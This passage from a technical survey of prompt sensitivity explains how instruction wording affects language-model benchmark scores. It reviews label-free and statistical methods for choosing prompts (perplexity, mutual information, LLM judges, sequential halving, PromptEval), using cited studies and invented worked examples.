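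Adding detail to a prompt helps some tasks more than others. In *DETAIL Matters* (2025), moving from a vague prompt to a detailed one raised the score on mathematical problems from 0.45 to 0.92, but on commonsense inference only from 0.71 to 0.79. On decision-making, the vague, moderate and detailed prompts scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.54. A detailed prompt can guide the model's reasoning as well as remove ambiguity, so the large gain in mathematics may not come only from removing ambiguity.

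#### How readily the model answers yes

On yes-or-no tasks, an instruction can change how much evidence the model needs before it answers "yes". Marchenko and Somov (2026) tested this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* using CivilComments, where the model decides whether an online comment is toxic. They compared a starting prompt with 36 others. Of these, 25 came from prompt optimizers, which are programs that write and test instructions automatically. The other 11 changed only the line about what to do when unsure, making it more or less strict.

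Of the 36 prompts, 31 significantly changed worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. But none significantly improved balanced accuracy, the mean of the two. The prompts mostly reduced mistakes on one type of comment while increasing them on the other.

Such an exchange can still determine which prompt wins on a given dataset. If a share $\pi$ of the comments are toxic, ordinary accuracy is

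$$A = \pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{TNR},$$

where TPR is the accuracy on toxic comments and TNR the accuracy on harmless ones. Take two invented prompts. The cautious one has a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 90%, and the eager one has 85% and 70%. If half the comments are toxic, the eager prompt wins by 77.5% to 75%. If a tenth are toxic, the cautious prompt wins by 87% to 71.5%. The model behaves in the same way on each kind of comment in both datasets, but the best prompt is different.

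#### Ceilings and floors

A better instruction can't raise scores much on an easy dataset. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96.3% on ARC-Challenge with the judge, so a better instruction could have added at most 3.7 points. Low sensitivity to the instruction on such a test is weak evidence that the model will be stable on a harder one.

Very low accuracy can also hide sensitivity to wording, because a model's score stays the same when it switches from one wrong option to another. In the medical study by Alkaeed and colleagues, rewording changed whether Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct on 15% of MedQA questions, the smallest share of any model tested. But the model got only 29% of the original questions right, and 11% of the rewordings changed its answer.

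Ceilings explain the differences between benchmarks less clearly. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt variants accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and less on the other four tests. They conjecture that many models now have similar knowledge of what these two tests cover, so the models differ mainly in robustness. Another possibility for GPQA is that the weaker models were guessing.

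### Why the best instruction depends on the model

Models also differ in which style of prompt works best for them. *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) is an early large study of this. It had seven open models grade translations and summaries, and measured how well their grades correlated with human ratings. It combined three basic layouts, 24 task descriptions and ten answer formats into 720 templates. Some formats required a number and others a verbal label, such as "catastrophic" or "marvelous".

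Leiter and Eger then looked at the best 2% of templates for each task and found large differences between models. Verbal labels appeared in 90.2% of the best templates for Llama3-70B and 80.4% of those for Tower, but in only 8% of those for Orca. Templates that asked for step-by-step reasoning made up 86.2% of the best for Tower, but under 10% of the best for four of the seven models.

Some of these patterns held across datasets. Each layout's share of the best templates changed by less than 12% between two translation datasets. The task descriptions were less consistent, and two of them seemed to swap ranks between datasets. This suggests that an answer format that suits a model is more likely to work on a new dataset than a particular tone or phrase is. The median score of a format or description over many templates predicted its performance in a new setting better than its maximum score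 did.

The models are now old, and scoring may also have affected these results. The software found no grade in 12.7% of the replies in the main experiment and substituted an average. It also cut replies off at 180 tokens, which could penalize a model that reasons at length before giving its grade. A format may therefore have appeared to work best for a model partly because it made the model's answers easier to extract.

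#### Step-by-step reasoning

Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on prompts with word-level noise. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, although it helped little on two of the six benchmarks. An instruction that asks for only an answer letter can therefore do worse than one that lets the model reason first.

Reasoning improved robustness much less, reducing the average loss from the noise only from 2.79 points to 2.38. It is also unclear how often ordinary rewordings change how much a model reasons. This cause presumably matters less for models that reason before every answer regardless of the instruction, but the comparison with Claude does not test that.

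#### Formats seen in training

Another possible cause is that models do best with formats that were common in their training. Leiter and Eger suggest this because Orca and Platypus2, which share some training data, both did best with numbers, while the two Llama 3 models did better with labels. This is a conjecture, since models from the same family have much else in common.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence that familiarity matters in general. In earlier work, models trained to follow instructions did consistently worse with valid phrasings that they had not seen in training. That finding does not explain why one model does better with labels and another with numbers. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different formats and see whether their best instructions differed.

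#### Instructions that fail on another model

A transfer test by Marchenko and Somov gives the clearest evidence that an instruction can be specific to a model. Prompt optimizers had searched for good instructions using Gemma 3 12B's answers. Four of the resulting prompts significantly improved the model's balanced accuracy on the group of examples where the starting prompt did worst. Two of the four were for detecting toxic comments, and they improved accuracy on that task's worst group, comments in Amharic, by 5.5 and 6.1 points. The other two were for deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, and the worst group there was a genre called "verbatim".

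Marchenko and Somov ran the four prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the starting prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma, and largely the same groups were hard for them. On GPT-4o-mini, all four gains became losses, and the two for the contradiction task were statistically significant. On Qwen3-235B, one of the two contradiction gains again became a significant loss, the other disappeared, and both toxicity gains became slight or clear losses.

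The winner's curse could explain why a gain shrinks toward zero on a new test, but not why it becomes a significant loss. The effect on Gemma also significantly exceeded the effect on the other model in all eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 9.8 points. The optimized instructions apparently corrected mistakes particular to Gemma.

Marchenko and Somov measured how each of the 25 optimizer prompts for CivilComments changed worst-class accuracy on Gemma and on GPT-4o-mini. The effects were highly repeatable within each model, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 between two halves of the test. The correlation between the two models was only 0.28, so a prompt that made one model stricter often didn't have the same effect on the other.

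This test covers only four gains on two classification tasks, each measured on one group of examples, and prompts for other kinds of work may transfer better. But checking whether a prompt transfers is cheap, as running the relevant prompts on a second model cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per benchmark.

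## Choosing an instruction with few or no labelled examples

Comparing instructions is easy with labelled examples, but many people need an instruction before they have any. Revising an instruction by eye is unreliable. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people repeatedly revised prompts for a data-labelling task without correct labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only 9 had improved accuracy.

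Researchers have proposed several quantities that anyone can compute without labels and that might still track accuracy.

### Lowest perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $L$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_L$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) measures a template's perplexity by inserting 1,000 unlabelled inputs into it, computing the perplexity of each full prompt without its answer, and averaging the results. To select prompts, the researchers start with a few handwritten ones and expand them to about a hundred by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them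 into other languages and back. They then keep the three with the lowest perplexity.

The idea is that a model does better with wording that was common in its training data. Gonen and colleagues first tried searching that data for their prompts, but only 9 of their 108 prompts for AG News, a news classification dataset, appeared there word for word. Perplexity can be used to estimate how familiar a prompt is to the model without requiring an exact match.

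On AG News with the model OPT-175B, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77, which strongly supports choosing low-perplexity prompts. On film reviews, the same model's correlation was slightly positive (0.14). Averaged over seven classification tasks, the three lowest-perplexity prompts beat the handwritten ones by 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 points with another large model, Bloom. But on AG News with Bloom, the low-perplexity prompts did far worse than the handwritten ones, scoring 51.0% compared with 63.5%.

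Perplexity also seems to miss much of what makes an instruction suit a particular model. OPT and Bloom shared an average of 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts.

Later comparisons were unfavourable. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, tested several label-free criteria on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each, and the prompts with the lowest perplexity did no better than the average prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts put the input in various places, whereas Gonen and colleagues always put it first. (*InstructEval* also found low-perplexity instructions weak.)

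### Highest mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, choose the template under which the model's answer depends most on the input. For each template, they insert $N$ unlabelled inputs, read off the model's probabilities for the permitted answers, and rescale these to add up to 1. This gives a distribution $P_i$ for each input $i$. The uncertainty of a distribution is its entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$, and the estimated mutual information is

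$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i).$$

The first term is large if the model's answers across the dataset are spread over the options. The second is small if the model is confident about each input. Here are three invented templates for a yes-or-no task where half the correct answers are "yes". With each template, the model gives 90% probability to the answer it chooses.

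| Invented figures | First term | Second term | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Always "yes" | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| Usually wrong | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 10% |

Selecting by mutual information correctly rules out the template that always produces "yes", even though the model is just as confident with it. But the first and third templates get the same score, because swapping the answers doesn't change mutual information. The third case could arise if an instruction asks whether a comment is harmless and the model answers as if asked whether it is toxic.

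A person would probably notice swapped answers after reading a few outputs, but a confident factual mistake is harder to spot. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a model's uncertainty is an especially poor guide to its correctness on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because models reproduce those misconceptions with high confidence.

The first term is also higher for balanced answers, even when the right answers are unbalanced. Suppose that 90% of comments are harmless and the rest are toxic. A template that labels every comment correctly with full confidence has a mutual information of 0.47. One that labels half the comments toxic, also with full confidence, has a mutual information of 1, although its accuracy can't exceed 60%.

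Sorensen and colleagues give calibration as one reason the method should work anyway. A calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident, so a template that makes it more confident should also make it more accurate. They tested 20 templates on each of eight datasets, using 500 inputs per dataset and eight models. With the largest model, GPT-3 175B, the selected template beat the average template on every dataset and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the average template and the best one.

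The method was less reliable with smaller models, and on two of the datasets its success with GPT-3 depended on a single good template. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee high accuracy.

They also compared the method with choosing the template that got the most answers right on a few labelled examples. When there were very few examples, choosing by mutual information on the same inputs gave better templates, even though it ignored the labels. The comparison puts choosing by accuracy at somewhat of a disadvantage, because with two examples accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many templates tie.

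In the larger comparison by Yang and colleagues, no criterion was best on every dataset. With OPT-2.7B, the best existing criterion, which resembles the first term above, reached 87.8% of the macro-F1 of the best single prompt. Variants of mutual information reached 95%, and 96.9% when Yang and colleagues also divided each answer's probability by its average over all inputs to correct a general bias toward one answer.

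These percentages are not directly comparable to Sorensen and colleagues' 90%, because they are shares of the whole score, and even a random prompt would do fairly well on that scale. Yang and colleagues compared many variants on the same 13 datasets, which probably makes the best one look better than it is. They also left out highly unbalanced datasets, where the method is most likely to go wrong.

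### Lowest sensitivity to changes in the input

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, keep the prompt fixed and alter part of the test input. (Prompt sensitivity, by contrast, concerns changes to the prompt.) They collect the model's predictions for the original input and for $n$ altered versions. If the most common prediction occurs $f_m$ times, the sensitivity is

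$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}.$$

With nine altered versions and eight matching predictions out of ten, $s = 0.2$. The evaluator averages $s$ over inputs and picks the prompt with the lowest average, because an answer that flips after a small change probably rests on little information. Earlier work had also found such answers more likely to be wrong.

Lu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and accuracy, or −0.55 when the model always picked its most probable token instead of sampling. Even the weaker correlation overstates how useful sensitivity is for choosing an instruction. The data pool six models, so part of the correlation may exist only because better models are more stable. The data also include two prompts that state the correct answer, and most of the models repeated that answer however the rest of the input changed.

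A fairer test is to compare two prompts on the same model and dataset. Lu and colleagues do this on a commonsense test with five options, using prompts with and without background knowledge written by a language model. The less sensitive prompt was more accurate for only three of the six models. Choosing it would have lost the most accuracy on Flan-T5-770M, where it scored 26% and the other prompt scored 76%. An instruction that produces the same answer to every question has a sensitivity of zero, so a rule that picks the least sensitive prompt would choose it.

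### Five labelled examples

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested whether a few labels are enough to avoid these failures. Each task had five labelled examples, which had to serve both as demonstrations and as the evidence for choosing a prompt. Counting correct answers would be nearly useless with so few examples, because at a true accuracy of 70% the standard error is 20 points.

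Perez and colleagues instead used the model's loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer and distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. They computed it in two ways. Leave-one-out cross-validation puts four examples in the prompt as demonstrations and measures the loss on the fifth. It repeats this until each example has been the one left out, then averages:

$$\mathrm{CV}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}, p).$$

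Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $D_{-i}$ the other labelled examples.

Minimum description length uses only the examples that came earlier. The model answers the first question with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on:

$$\mathrm{MDL}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log P(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}, p).$$

The name comes from data compression. If two people have the same model and questions, the summed loss is the length of the message one must send to tell the other the answers. A prompt that makes the answers easy to compress has captured some of the pattern behind them, so it should also do well on new questions. This version takes less compute than cross-validation because it gets all five losses from one pass through the model instead of five.

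The main experiment tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 relations from LAMA. In this test, the model completes statements of fact, such as where Dante was born. Each relation had up to 16 candidate prompts, and 12 on average. Perez and colleagues averaged the results over all 120 orders of the five examples, so they do not depend on one particular order.

These were the results in 2021:

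- The selected prompts were 5–7 points less accurate than the best prompts, and closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average and the best.
- For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Minimum description length did so about 55% of the time.
- There was about a 27% chance that selection lowered accuracy by around 13% compared with the average prompt.
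- With GPT-3 175B, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

More labels did not clearly help, at least up to 40 examples and for models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. More computation and a penalty for prompts whose loss varied a lot did not clearly help either. Results were similar on three classification tasks, although each had only three or four candidate prompts.

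The chosen prompt was slightly better than a random one on average, but a user with one task could not rely on any gain. The experiment is weaker evidence about assistant models, which people now usually prompt zero-shot.

#### The labels behind earlier few-shot results

Perez and colleagues used these results to criticize earlier work. The "5" in a "5-shot" score doesn't include labelled examples that researchers used to write or choose the prompt. According to Perez and colleagues, GPT-3's developers had tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to raise accuracy on large validation sets. CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Its developers had tuned its "zero-shot" prompts on the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set, and reported a 5% gain in accuracy from the prompts alone.

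Perez and colleagues call this "tuned few-shot learning". They argue that the examples used for tuning should count toward the number of labelled examples, and that the fair comparison is with methods that train on the same number.

Perez and colleagues also showed that hidden labels can change a ranking. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, averaged 77.3 on the SuperGLUE benchmark with training settings chosen on validation data. When they chose two of those settings using only the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0 with cross-validation and 73.4 with minimum description length, below the 74.1 and 76.8 of two older methods. The comparison shows that ADAPET's lead depended on hidden labels. It does not establish which method is best without them, because it used the older methods' published scores.

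### Judges instead of labels

The probability-based criteria are harder to apply to closed models that don't provide token probabilities, and to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. An evaluator can instead sample several answers and measure how often they agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement correlated with correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset. However, the agreement rate is not the probability that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

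Several recent methods use a language model as a judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) runs two prompts on the same unlabelled input and has a judge compare the outputs. The judge picks the answer it considers correct, or the better reasoning if the answers match. The method concentrates its comparisons on pairs of prompts whose order is still uncertain. One prompt beats another if it wins over half of their comparisons, and the method selects the prompt that beats the most others.

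Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B both to answer and to judge, and got the highest accuracy of any label-free method they tested on 13 of 16 BIG-bench Hard tasks. To see how much accuracy was lost by not using labels, they also selected instructions from the same pools by accuracy on a labelled development set. On most tasks the two choices scored within 4 points of each other. On Web of Lies, where the model works out who is telling the truth, accuracy was 76.6% without an added instruction, 94.2% with the judge's choice and 97.9% with the labelled choice. On Geometric, it was 43.4% without an added instruction, 59.8% with the judge's choice and 71.2% with the labelled choice.

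The difference between the two tasks seems to come from the judge. When two prompts gave different answers, Llama chose the right one 85% of the time on Web of Lies but only 59% on Geometric, where guessing would give 50%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, these figures rose to 99% and 87%, and the resulting prompts on Geometric were better.

This is progress for someone who will run a cheap model and can afford a stronger one as the judge, although the stronger model is in effect supplying the labels. Someone who wants the best instruction for the strongest available model has no stronger judge to use. Wu and colleagues also warn that their method optimizes for what the judge prefers, which may be style.

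*PrefPO* (2026), which also uses a language model to compare outputs, reports similarly mixed results. Removing the labels made a substantial difference on only three of nine BIG-bench Hard tasks. But on a task about ambiguous sentences, adding training examples raised accuracy only when they were labelled, probably because the judging model could not reliably pick the better output.

Recent papers also propose scores that need no judge. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) computes a risk score for each of five rewordings of a problem before the model writes anything. The lowest-risk wording gave the best answer, or tied for it, 83% of the time. Because ties count, a random pick would succeed more than a fifth of the time. The method chooses a wording for each problem, so it does not show which single instruction is best for a dataset. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) combines likelihood, stability,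 mutual information and entropy to predict whether a prompt's accuracy exceeds 50%, but training this predictor requires prompts whose accuracy is already known.

Choosing an instruction without labels has become more practical, mainly because judges are better. None of these papers repeats Perez and colleagues' five-label test on current models, so it is unclear how much choosing with so few labels has improved. He and colleagues (2025) found that DSPy, a popular program for optimizing prompts, still struggled when it had few correct labels.

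Someone without labels can also combine several prompts instead of choosing one. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had models rate items under 58 prompts. For models including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, the average rating correlated better with the gold standard than the ratings from any single prompt did. The drawback is that each item takes 58 model calls. Selecting prompts by mutual information can reduce that number. Sorensen and colleagues found that combining the five templates with the highest mutual information did at least as well as combining all 20 on seven of eight datasets.

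## Choosing an instruction with a labelled development set

Someone with a few hundred labelled examples can run every candidate instruction on all of them and keep the one with the most correct answers. This works well for rejecting bad instructions but is much less reliable for finding the best of several good ones. The accuracies of good instructions often differ by only a point or two, which is less than the noise in a development set of ordinary size.

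### How many examples it takes to tell two prompts apart

Suppose a model answers the same $n$ questions under two prompts. Questions that it gets right under both, or wrong under both, add nothing to the difference between the scores. If it gets $b$ questions right only under the first prompt and $c$ only under the second, the measured gap is $(b-c)/n$. Let $q = (b+c)/n$ be the share of questions on which the two prompts disagree. As long as the gap is small, its standard error is about

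$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

If two prompts disagree on 15% of questions, the gap between their accuracies has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15/100}$, or 3.9 points, on 100 questions. For a 2-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 1 point, which requires $0.15/0.01^2 = 1{,}500$ questions.

Even with 1,500 questions, the difference would be significant only about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true gap as often as above it. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap with a chosen probability. For an 80% chance at the usual 5% false-positive rate, the formula gives $(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.15/0.02^2$, or about 2,900 questions.

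But choosing a prompt does not require a significant result. The table shows how often the better of two prompts gets the higher score if they disagree on 15% of questions. (It uses a normal approximation and splits ties evenly.)

| Questions | Standard error of the gap | Right choice, true gap of 2 points | Right choice, true gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 64% | 82% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 70% | 90% |
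| 200 | 2.7 | 77% | 97% |
| 500 | 1.7 | 88% | over 99% |
| 1,500 | 1.0 | 98% | over 99% |

With 100 questions and a true gap of 2 points between two prompts, someone who picks the higher scorer chooses the worse prompt 30% of the time, but each mistake lowers the expected score by only 2 points. That may be acceptable for a product, but it is not enough to support a published claim that one prompt beats another.

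The 15% disagreement rate is a realistic assumption. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts for classifying scanned documents, and resolves differences of about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents and 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. If those margins are 95% intervals, the prompts disagreed on about 12% of the large set and 4–15% of the small one. Disagreement can also be higher. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examines methods for choosing which video frames to show a model, and calculates the smallest gap each comparison could detect 80% of the time. With 200 questions, that gap was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while the literature reports gains of 1 to 5 points.

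All of this assumes that both prompts are tested on the same questions. If each prompt had its own set of 100 questions and accuracy were near 70%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 6.5 points instead of 3.9.

Some of the disagreement comes from randomness in how the model writes its answers. An evaluator who has few labels but can run the model more times can reduce this part by sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this randomness is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions when comparing two models, so averaging is often worthwhile.

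A very small development set can hide a large difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sequences of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but on 120 fresh examples one scored 8.34 points higher. It got every example right that the other did, plus ten more. If the two sequences were equally good, all ten disagreements would favor the same one only about once in 500 times.

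### The top prompt keeps changing

More candidates make the choice harder. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, sort 120 customer-support tickets under eight prompts. Arawjo then drew 20 tickets at random 5,000 times, each time picking the prompt that scored highest on them. The pick was not the best prompt 43% of the time, whereas a random pick would miss a single best prompt 88% of the time.

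Eight prompts make 28 pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair at the usual 5% level will probably find some false differences. Arawjo's software widens the intervals to allow for this. It ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, but in 97% of draws of 80. With 80 tickets it also ruled out about two of the other seven prompts, but never the best one. A real evaluator might do somewhat worse, because the 80 tickets came from the same 120 that defined which prompt was best.

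Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, studied the same problem with 20 handwritten prompts per benchmark. They tested three small open models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, on GSM8K and MMLU. Each experiment had five runs, and each run ranked all 20 prompts on its own random subset of 50, 100 or 200 questions. These are the results with 200 questions:

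| Model and benchmark | Mean rank correlation between runs | Pairs of runs with the same top prompt | Different winners in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the same prompt ranks first in every run, because the correlation depends on all 20 prompts and is high if the same ones do badly each time. Du and colleagues find that most changes in rank are among prompts with similar average scores, so picking the wrong one may lower the score only slightly.

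Larger subsets clearly helped the overall ranking. The correlation, averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, rose from 0.53 with 50 questions to 0.79 with 200. The share of pairs with the same winner went from 13% to 25% to 18%, which shows no clear trend, although five runs are too few to measure it well. (Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the more stable benchmark, but in their results that is true only of Qwen.)

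On GSM8K with 200 questions, any two runs shared about 80% of their top three prompts for Mistral, 77% for Phi and 37% for Qwen. On MMLU, the overlap was 40% for all three models. The overlap expected by chance is 15%. Keeping a shortlist is therefore safer than keeping only the top-scoring prompt, at least until there is more data.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Du and colleagues also tried a selection rule that penalizes prompts whose scores vary. If a prompt's scores over $K$ runs have mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its lower confidence bound is

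$$LCB = \bar{s} - z\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}},$$

and the evaluator picks the prompt with the highest bound. Du and colleagues set $z$ to 1. As an invented example, take four runs in which one prompt averages 71% with a standard deviation of 6 points and another averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2. Their bounds are 68 and 69, so the rule picks the second prompt although its average is lower.

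To test the rule, Du and colleagues chose a prompt using four of the five runs and measured its accuracy on the fifth, repeating this for each run. Choosing by the lower bound did better than choosing by the mean in 6 of 18 settings, worse in 4 and the same in 8. The average gain was 0.4 points. In one setting, Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, the lower bound raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%, and the average change over the other 17 was approximately zero. Du and colleagues write that the rule always matched or beat the mean on GSM8K, but their table has two exceptions.

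The rule should help little in this setup, because the models always picked their most probable token and a prompt's score should therefore vary only with the questions drawn. That variation depends on the prompt's accuracy and the number of questions, so any difference in measured $\sigma$ between two equally accurate prompts over four runs would be chance. Qwen's GSM8K results may be an exception. With 200 questions, accuracy on the held-out run had a standard deviation of 15.8 points under the mean rule, and random draws of questions explain only about 3 points. Something else probably differed between those runs, and a penalty for erratic scores could help there.

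A lower bound makes more sense when some candidates have been tested on many more questions than others. A score of 80% on 10 questions is much weaker evidence than 78% on 200, so it receives a larger penalty.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Testing every candidate equally wastes calls on clearly bad prompts. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about them only by playing. In best-arm identification with a fixed budget, the gambler tries to identify the best machine after a set number of plays, and winnings along the way don't matter. Here each prompt is a machine, and each play is one model call on one labelled question.

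Their framework, TRIPLE, includes a method called sequential halving. It divides the budget into equal rounds. In each round, it tests all remaining prompts the same number of times, then drops the worse half. The invented example here has eight prompts and 240 calls, split into three rounds of 80. The entries are running totals of correct answers.

| Invented figures | After round 1 (10 questions each) | After round 2 (20 more) | After round 3 (40 more) |
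|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 8 of 10 | 22 of 30 | 50 of 70 |
| Prompt B | 5 of 10 | dropped | |
| Prompt C | 7 of 10 | 23 of 30 | **54 of 70** |
| Prompt D | 4 of 10 | dropped | |
| Prompt E | 7 of 10 | 19 of 30 | dropped |
| Prompt F | 6 of 10 | dropped | |
| Prompt G | 8 of 10 | 21 of 30 | dropped |
| Prompt H | 3 of 10 | dropped | |

Prompt C wins, although it was behind A and G after the first round. The two finalists each get 70 questions, compared with 30 if the evaluator had divided the calls equally. This method can eliminate a good prompt early. A prompt with a true accuracy of 75% has about an 8% chance of getting five or fewer of its first ten questions right, which would have eliminated it in this example.

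Shi and colleagues tested this with 30 prompts and 150 calls, an average of five per prompt. On 12 tasks, the prompt chosen by sequential halving was on average 15% more accurate than the one chosen by equal testing, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This is a relative gain, such as from 60% to 69%. They chose the 12 tasks from a set of 47, excluding those where every prompt did very well or very badly, so the average gain over all tasks is probably smaller.

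The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With ten calls per prompt, a variant that can drop a prompt after any call was still 9.7% ahead of equal testing. With 30 calls per prompt, all the methods did about equally well. Shi and colleagues conclude that by then every method can identify the best prompt. That seems too strong, because with 30 questions, the measured gap between two prompts that disagree on 15% of questions has a standard error of about 7 points. More likely, all the methods found similarly good prompts.

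Elimination can't start if there are more prompts than calls. For this case, TRIPLE uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One variant groups similar prompts, finds the best group, then searches within it. Another learns to predict a prompt's accuracy from its embedding and drops the prompts with the lowest predictions. With 150 prompts and 100 calls, both variants beat two earlier embedding-based methods by 16% to 45% on average.

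*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) extends elimination to prompts that must meet a second requirement. In each round, elimination depends on both a prompt's main score and whether it seems to meet that requirement.

### Filling in a sparse table of scores

Elimination evaluates a prompt using only its own results or those of similar prompts. PromptEval, Maia Polo and colleagues' method for estimating the distribution of scores over prompts, also uses the other prompts' results to estimate how hard each question is. If nearly every prompt fails on a question, failing on it is weak evidence against any particular prompt.

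Picture a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each question, where most of the cells are empty. PromptEval assumes that the probability of a correct answer to question $j$ under prompt $i$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the prompt and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the question. A prompt with $\theta = 1$ succeeds 73% of the time on a question with $\beta = 0$ and 27% of the time on one with $\beta = 2$. Designers of school tests use the same model, with pupils in place of prompts.

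The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which cells to fill. Each new call goes to a prompt with the fewest tests so far, and to a question with the fewest tests among those that the prompt has not yet had.
2. Find the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that make the observed marks most probable. This is a logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
3. Predict the empty cells.
4. Average each row, using the real marks where they exist and the predictions elsewhere.

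Better versions estimate $\theta_i$ from features of the prompt, such as its embedding or number of line breaks, so that data on one prompt also informs the estimates for similar prompts.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. They had the complete tables, so they could hide most of the cells and check the estimates against the full results. On MMLU, with 100 templates and 15 open models, PromptEval estimated the quantiles of the score distribution accurately with as many calls as running two templates in full, or 2% of the table. Even its simplest version was much more accurate than averaging each prompt's observed marks. The median was easy to estimate with 200 calls per task, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. PromptEval's advantage over averaging was smaller with a fifth as many templates.

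Choosing a prompt depends on the top of the distribution, which is hard to estimate. But when Maia Polo and colleagues combined PromptEval with elimination, the prompt it chose on each of the three benchmarks was closer in accuracy to the best one than the prompt chosen by TRIPLE's prediction-based variant.

The basic model assumes that a better prompt is better on every question. This is a simplification, because Meincke and colleagues found 60-point effects in opposite directions on individual GPQA questions. It probably affects predictions of a prompt's average less than predictions about any one question.

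### Varying several features at once

Prompts also share parts, and an evaluator can use this to learn faster. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 250 million model outputs. Its multiple-choice prompts combine five features in over 6,500 ways: the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options, the separator between them, their order, and whether the prompt includes demonstrations. Open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from each of 78 datasets.

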